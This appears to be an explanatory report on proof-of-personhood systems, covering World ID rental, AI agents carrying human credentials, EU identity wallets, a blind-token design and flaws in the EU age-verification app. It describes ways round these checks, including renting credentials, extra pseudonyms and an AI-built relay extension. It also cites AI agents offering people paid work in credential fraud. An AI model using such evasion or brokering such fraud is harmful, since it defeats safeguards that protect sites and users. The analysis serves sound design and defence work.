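Published prices are only a rough guide to the cost of renting a World ID. Kenyans accepted $45 in tokens for a scan, and a buyer in Seoul offered about $90 for an i-PIN. Both were one-off payments, and the Kenyan payment bought an enrolment rather than control of an account. A monthly rent could be much lower. If 1% of World's 18 million users were willing to rent out their IDs, operators would have 180,000 to choose from.

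### Agents that carry a credential

World now encourages verified people to authorise AI agents to use their World ID. With AgentKit, released in test form in March 2026, an agent can show a site that a unique person authorised it without revealing who. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that AgentKit works with x402, a payment system that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed for agents.

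This is useful for limits that should apply to people rather than programs. A shop that sells two concert tickets per person could limit Alice's agents to two tickets in total, even if she runs fifty. If the limit applied to each agent, she could get more tickets by starting more agents.

But a site cannot tell whether the agent belongs to Alice or to a stranger who pays her, because in both cases she authorises a program that presents a valid proof. A ban on delegation would not solve this, because someone willing to rent out a credential could hand over the phone. The realistic aim is to keep each credential's quota small enough that renting the credential is not worthwhile.

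Asking a person to approve each action gives stronger evidence. World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a person approved a particular action by an AI system. If Alice's agent tries to transfer $5,000, her phone could show her the amount and recipient and ask her to confirm with a face scan. This protects Alice from an agent that misbehaves, but the bank is still at risk if she has agreed to approve whatever a stranger's agent requests.

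### Face checks, deposits and expiry

World uses Face Auth to counter the renting of World IDs. It compares a new selfie with the Orb's photograph on the phone. In *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a letter to US financial regulators, World Foundation acknowledges that credentials of any kind may be "stolen, transferred, shared". It recommends "human continuity" checks before risky actions, to confirm that the person present is the one who enrolled.

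These checks work well against outright sales, because a seller who has left with the money cannot supply a face every week. They work less well against renting, since the owner can stay involved. If a check takes a minute and the owner accepts $2 an hour, each check adds about three cents to the operator's costs, so daily checks would add about $1 a month per owner. This labour cost is small, but AI cannot remove it unless it can fake the face. Idena's sessions imposed a similar cost, and puppeteers paid it.

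Daily checks would take honest users half an hour a month. If 1% of checks wrongly failed, World would turn away 180,000 people a day, and the same people might fail repeatedly. The foundation's letter lists as risks biased biometric systems and the exclusion of people who cannot use them. It makes more sense to require a face check only before an important action, such as a large payment or a change of account recovery details.

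Running the check on the phone keeps the photograph with its owner, but the site has to trust that nobody has tampered with the phone. *BioBind* describes a draft World design that instead sends images to protected hardware in a data centre. That hardware is harder for a dishonest phone owner to manipulate, but people would have to let images of their faces leave their phones.

A deposit would make it more expensive to rent a credential without using biometrics. Suppose each holder puts down $50 and loses it if a site proves abuse. With a 10% chance of being caught, an owner would want an extra $5 to rent out the credential. A $500 deposit would add $50 to the rental price and stop many more schemes, but hardly anyone with a low income could afford to join. Even with a $50 deposit, if sites wrongly accused one in a thousand of World's users, 18,000 people would lose a total of $900,000. The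 system would also need a way to take the deposit without revealing who owned the pseudonym used for the abuse.

If a World ID expires, an operator who bought it has to keep going back to the owner, who can then quit or demand more money. Automatic renewal on a phone achieves little, because the owner can leave the phone with the operator. A yearly visit to an Orb would be a stronger test, since the owner would have to have their eyes scanned again. If each trip took an hour, World's users would spend 18 million hours a year on these visits. Many could not go, because most of them live outside North America and World is reducing its presence in most of its markets.

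## The European wallet as a source of anonymous proof of personhood

World scans people's eyes because it has no other way to tell whether they have enrolled before. European governments already keep records of their residents, and EU law requires every member state to offer those residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Porcelli proposes using these wallets to issue anonymous tokens, each showing a website that a person vouches for a visitor. Nobody would have to enrol again or give up new biometric data. The tokens protect their holders' anonymity well, but the wallet rules don't yet let an issuer limit how many tokens one person collects.

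### What the wallet holds and which countries have one

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that stores official documents, such as an identity card or driving licence, and lets people log in and sign. A member state signs the wallet's core credential, called person identification data (PID), which contains details such as the holder's name and date of birth. Each PID must be unique within the state that issues it, so the state has already done the deduplication that a personhood issuer needs. A European Commission discussion paper that Porcelli cites accepts possession of a PID as enough evidence that a user is human, provided something limits its re-use.

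People can choose whether to use the wallet, but many services must accept it. Public services must do so from the end of 2026, and some private companies, in fields such as banking and telecommunications, from the end of 2027, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's guide *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*.

Few countries will be ready on time. *EU digital wallet* (Euronews, 2026) reported that only three had delivered a wallet by mid-September. On 2 December, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026) quoted the Latvian official Gatis Ozols as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still developing the certification requirements, so a country can have a working app that nobody has certified, which may explain why the counts differ. *Europe's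 digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that Romania, for example, launched its app around the start of September.

Even Estonia, with its long experience of e-IDs, only invited bids for its wallet in May 2026, and RIA expects that agreeing a contract could take about a year. A progress report from the Council of the EU nevertheless listed the wallet as the only one of 42 recommendations with "significant progress". That rating reflects all 27 states' work on developing a wallet and gives little indication of when people will be able to use one.

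### Why a site cannot simply ask the wallet

Suppose a discussion forum asks Alice's wallet for proof that she is a person. The wallet can leave out her name, birthday and every other detail, but it still has to send the state's signature on her PID and proof that her phone holds the matching key. The signature is the same every time, so sites can match it as easily as a serial number.

If the state gave a wallet holder single-use copies of her credential, each with a different signature, sites could no longer use the signature to link her visits, but the state could still identify her from any copy that a site passed back.

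Registration is the other obstacle. From 24 December 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (European Commission, 2025) requires any organisation that wants to rely on wallets to register in the member state where it is established. It must give its name, address and contact details, and list the data it will request for each purpose. A certificate authority authorised by the state then issues an access certificate that identifies the organisation to people's wallets.

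These rules adopt several fixes from the web's certificate system. Anyone can search the public registers for current and past certificates. A registrar can suspend an organisation that asks for more data than it registered to request, and must tell the certificate provider within 24 hours. The organisation receives reasons for the suspension and, unlike an expelled CA, can appeal. However, Certificate Transparency logging applies only "where relevant".

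This is reasonable for a bank that needs a customer's legal name, but a hobby forum that wants only a yes or no would have to go through the same process.

### One issuer between the wallets and the sites

Porcelli puts a token issuer between the wallets and the sites, so that only the issuer has to deal with wallets. The issuer changes its signing key at regular intervals, and the life of one key is called an epoch. With an epoch of 30 days, the system would work like this:

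1. Alice's browser asks the issuer for tokens.
2. The issuer asks her wallet to show a valid PID without any personal details, and to supply a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer.
3. The issuer checks the state's signature, the expiry date and whether the state has revoked the PID. It records only the pseudonym and the number of refills.
4. The browser creates a fixed number of random tokens and masks them. The issuer signs them blind, and the browser removes the masks and stores the results.
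5. When Alice visits the forum, its server turns down the first request and names the issuers it accepts. The browser tries again with a token attached.
6. The server checks the signature with the issuer's public key, rejects any token it has already seen, and opens a session for a limited time.

The issuer takes no part in the last two steps and does not learn of the visit. Tokens expire with the key that signed them, so sites need no revocation list. A public issuer list contains the current keys, and Alice's browser masks its tokens only for the key on that list, so the issuer can't mark her by using a different key just for her.

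The web side of this already exists, since Cloudflare and Apple use the same standard, Privacy Pass, to let people skip puzzles. However, the current issuers vouch for a device or a solved puzzle rather than a person.

Website operators would also prove that they are people. The issuer would blind-sign the site's domain name, and the visitor's browser could then display a badge. Sites could also admit search engines and other crawlers that sign their requests.

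Porcelli argues that a forum would not have to register, because the regulation covers organisations that rely on wallets and the forum relies only on tokens. This reading is plausible but not certain, because the regulation also requires organisations to declare any intermediary through which they use wallets, and a regulator might decide that a token issuer is one.

### Adding up the tokens

The design limits how many separate visitors one person can be at one site during one epoch:

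N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

N is the number of visitors, and each k is the number of tokens that one of the site's accepted issuers gives a person. If the forum accepts three issuers that give out 30, 20 and 10 tokens, Alice can appear as at most 60 different visitors there in a month.

Realistic limits would be much higher, because Alice needs tokens for every site she visits. Her browser shouldn't use the same token at two sites, since the sites could then tell they had the same visitor. If she starts 20 sessions a day, she needs 600 tokens a month. Each issuer has to allow for people who use no other issuer, so each of the three might give every user 600. A troll who used all three could then appear as 1,800 different visitors on one forum each month.

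This would still help a publisher keep out crawlers. If each session lasts an hour and allows 100 pages, one person's programs could fetch at most 180,000 pages a month. That is a lot, but a company that wanted a hundred times as many would need a hundred people.

It would help a discussion forum less. The limit resets every epoch, so a troll who turned each token into an account could open 1,800 accounts in January and another 1,800 in February. As with any blind token, the forum also couldn't ban the person behind the accounts. Porcelli acknowledges that comments, edits and votes need a site-specific pseudonym, which this version of the design cannot provide.

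### Why one person can exceed the limit

The issuer counts tokens by pseudonym, but Alice's wallet creates the pseudonym. The current technical plans require wallets to let people hold several pseudonyms at one organisation and delete them. Alice can therefore collect 600 tokens, create a new pseudonym and collect another 600. If a refill takes a minute, she could have 36,000 tokens within an hour. She might also install a second wallet, or hold PIDs from two countries, since a PID has to be unique only within one country.

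An issuer could instead recognise her by the signature on her PID. But that would depend on the linkability that the design tries to avoid, and it would stop working if states issued single-use copies of it.

In its response to the Commission's plans, the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, argued that people should be able to use several pseudonyms at one site so that the site can't track everything they do there. For example, someone may want to keep family shopping separate from business orders. Each person would therefore need more than one pseudonym per site to protect their privacy, but the number would have to be fixed to enforce the limit.

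Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe a way to have both. Alice's wallet creates a secret number, called a seed, and the state puts a sealed version of it into her PID. To make a pseudonym, the wallet scrambles the seed together with the site's name and a counter:

pseudonym = F(seed, site, counter)

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. If the forum allows three accounts, Alice can use the counters 1, 2 and 3 to create three pseudonyms that look unrelated. A zero-knowledge proof shows the forum that each pseudonym comes from the seed in a valid PID and that the counter is within the limit. Quantum computers could link pseudonyms based on powers of a secret number. In one version, F is an ordinary keyed hash, which avoids this attack.

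This only works if the state accepts a single seed from each person and carries that seed over whenever it replaces the PID. All 27 states would also have to add a field to their PIDs. Porcelli's design avoids adding one so that it can work with existing wallets. The Commission's technical framework still requires a limited pseudonym, but the method wallets currently use does not support it.

### What an issuer, a state or a renter could do

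Porcelli checks the design against seven adversaries. The table gives the results for four of them, using the version that could be deployed with the first wallets:

| Adversary | A person vouches for every visitor | Identity stays hidden | Visits stay unlinkable | Visitors per person stay limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site working with an issuer | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| The state | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
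| Someone who rents out tokens | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Someone watching network traffic | Yes | No | No | Partly |

The last column never says "yes" because the limit applies to pseudonyms rather than people.

A dishonest issuer can't recognise a token it signed, even if the forum shows it the token, but it can compare the time of the visit with the times people collected tokens. If only three people collected one in the minute before the visit, the issuer can easily guess who the visitor is. Browsers should therefore collect tokens well in advance, so that the visitor could be any of, say, 50,000 people who collected one that month. The greater danger is an issuer that signs tokens without checking wallets. Every site that accepts its tokens would let in programs with nobody behind them until the issuer's key was removed from the list of accepted keys.

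**The state** learns nothing about tokens if it only issues PIDs. If it also runs the token issuer or obtains the issuer's records, it can see who collects tokens and how often, but not where they spend them. That could still endanger journalists and activists in a country where few other people use tokens. The state can also revoke a critic's PID. She could keep using her stored tokens until the epoch ended, at most a month later.

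A renter can sell only as many tokens as she has. If each person had one visit per site, she would lose her own place on a site by selling her visit. With 600 tokens she could sell 500 and hardly notice, and with extra pseudonyms she wouldn't have to give up any. Porcelli cites a study of an online marketplace where AI agents offer people work, including credential fraud and getting around authentication, for a median of $25.

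### The age app

The EU has built a similar system for proving only that someone is above a certain age. In April 2026, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* set out a common framework for age checks, and seven member states have been piloting the European Commission's app. A provider confirms someone's age and sends proofs to their phone, which sites can check without registering. This supports Porcelli's view that sites that accept tokens would not have to register either.

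The app also comes with a working issuer list, the European Commission's *Age Verification Trusted List*. Providers have to be on it, and each member state tells the Commission which providers in its territory belong there. A personhood system could copy this arrangement, but it would depend on every government to report its own careless issuers.

The European Commission's claim that the app "guarantees full anonymity" was too strong for iPhone users at launch. Biometric Update reported that zero-knowledge proofs were ready on Android, but that iPhones would receive a batch of single-use proofs instead. A provider that kept copies of these proofs could identify a user if a site gave it one, whereas the issuer of a blind token could not.

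Security researchers found faults in the app within hours of its release. Paul Moore, a consultant, showed that someone with access to the phone's files could delete the stored PIN, set a new one and keep using the owner's age proof, according to SOFX (2026). CybersecAsia's *EU age-verification app exposed as vulnerable within minutes after launch* (2026) reported that he could also change the limit on PIN attempts and switch off the biometric check. Another researcher, Baptiste Robert, confirmed many of the problems to Politico (*Brussels launched an age checking app*).

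The Commission's president had just called the app "technically ready", although the app's public code repository carried a warning against real-world use. One affected file was named after the EU wallet, which suggests that the app and the Commission's prototype wallet share code. This does not show that any national wallet has the same fault, but developers who reuse the code should check for it.

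Programmers can fix faults like these, but in July Moore demonstrated an attack that is harder to stop, described in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026). He used an AI model to build a browser extension that copies the code a site displays, sends it to a genuine phone elsewhere, and gets back a valid proof within seconds. The Commission replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to keep children from coming across harmful content by accident.

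One adult's phone could serve thousands of children this way, because an age check doesn't need to limit how often a person proves their age. A relay would also work against personhood tokens, but each visit would use up part of somebody's quota, so the attack would do less damage in Porcelli's system as long as the quota applied to each person.

### Proofs straight from an identity document

A phone could also prove, without a token issuer, that it holds a PID. The zero-knowledge method Longfellow works with the signatures governments already put on digital documents. According to Porcelli, it can show in under a second that a document has a valid signature, belongs to the phone presenting it, and has not expired or been revoked. The site never receives the signature, so it has nothing to compare with other sites or pass back to the state.

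The published version has to reveal at least one detail from the document, though it could be trivial. The Commission's prototype wallet does not enable these proofs, even though its software library includes them.

Two Longfellow proofs from Alice look no more alike than proofs from two strangers. This protects her privacy, but it also means that a site that asked only for a proof could not stop her from submitting as many as she liked. To count each person only once, the site would also need the proof to contain a site-specific pseudonym of the type Mayrhofer and colleagues describe.

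| What the site receives | Can sites match Alice? | Can a site and the issuer identify her? | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her PID, without personal details | Yes | Yes | One, if the site remembers the signature |
| A single-use copy of her PID | No | Yes | None |
| A single-use age proof | No | Yes | None |
| A blind token | No | Not from the token itself | Fails if she creates more pseudonyms |
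| A zero-knowledge proof | No | No | None |
| A zero-knowledge proof with a site-specific pseudonym | No | No | Fixed by the site or the system |

Porcelli considers the last option the best. Each person has one pseudonym per site and connects through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses. The forum could then ban Alice without knowing who she is, at least until the next epoch. But the forum would accept proofs directly from wallets, so it might still have to register.

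### The argument over government credentials

Supporters of this route say the most expensive work, checking each person, is already done. GOV.UK Verify paid companies about £22 for each new person they checked, and World had to build Orbs and pay people to visit them. A token issuer would only have to check a signature. The wallet is free, so poor people would have less reason to enrol for money or sell a credential they never wanted. The issuer would also appear in a public register, and a national authority could suspend it.

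In AK Europa's *Open letter concerning the fourth batch of eIDAS Implementing Acts* (2026), ten digital rights and consumer groups worry that the wallet will make it too easy to ask for names. The wallet is supposed to warn Alice if a site requests more data than it registered to request. To do this, it needs a second certificate that lists the permitted data, but each member state can decide whether to issue one. A company could therefore set up in a state that doesn't, and ask people across the EU for their names without triggering a warning.

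The groups also objected to a draft that would make a photograph of the holder's face compulsory in the PID. Another draft required wallets only to "hinder" tracking, although the underlying law forbids them to allow it. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups were still warning in September that the safeguards weren't ready.

Porcelli's design would avoid much of this, because ordinary sites would never query a wallet and regulators would have only a few issuers to watch. But it can't stop a forum from asking for Alice's name instead of a token. AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* explains that sites may not legally refuse pseudonyms unless another law requires identification. The open letter argues that this right is weak if a site never has to say which law applies.

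One of the critics' demands would make the limit harder to enforce. epicenter.works, a digital rights group, objects to a draft rule that would let a site request a pseudonym and identity data together, arguing that people should consent to each separately. Porcelli's issuer needs both in one step. Separate consent screens would satisfy the objection, as long as the wallet could still prove that the pseudonym and the PID belong to the same person.

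The wallet also depends on phone makers. It keeps its keys in tamper-resistant hardware, often a chip inside the phone, and Apple and Google control the software around that hardware on most phones. The age app has already given Android and iPhone users different levels of privacy. The open letter warns that large platforms could meet their legal duty to accept the wallet by offering their own login systems instead.

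Porcelli accepts that the design excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. Migrants without papers would probably be excluded too. About 450 million of the world's more than eight billion people live in the EU, so a global forum would have to accept other issuers.

Moore fears that the weaknesses of anonymous age checks will give governments a reason to demand names. That is a prediction rather than a finding, but personhood tokens would carry the same risk. If renting out tokens became common, a government could present a real-name rule like South Korea's as the obvious fix.

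### Old problems in a new system

Sites that used tokens would hold no registration numbers for thieves to steal, and the issuer couldn't track which sites people visit, as CAs could with live queries. Verify struggled because government departments could ignore it. Public services have to accept the European wallet, but no law requires anyone to accept Porcelli's tokens, so the first issuer would still have to persuade sites one at a time.

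The problem of the weakest issuer also applies to the states that issue PIDs. A token issuer that served the whole EU would accept PIDs from 27 states, and one careless or dishonest state could undermine it. If criminals bribed officials to register 10,000 people who don't exist, an honest token issuer would give the criminals six million tokens a month. Porcelli finds that there would still be a person behind every visitor even if the state were an adversary, but this assumes that states issue PIDs only to real people.

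Estonia's problem could also recur. A flaw in one popular phone chip could expose keys in many countries at once, and most of those countries would have less experience than Estonia in replacing them. Experts have also begun to doubt the cryptography the wallets may use. Many PIDs will probably carry elliptic-curve signatures, and Porcelli's tokens use RSA, so a forger who broke either could get past the limit.

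Changing keys also causes a surge in demand, because all tokens expire when the epoch ends and everyone needs new ones at the same time. If 50 million people each collected 600 tokens on the first day, the issuer would have to make about 347,000 signatures a second. Publishing the next key a week early would let the issuer spread out the renewals, as with short-lived credentials, and reduce the load to about 50,000 signatures a second.
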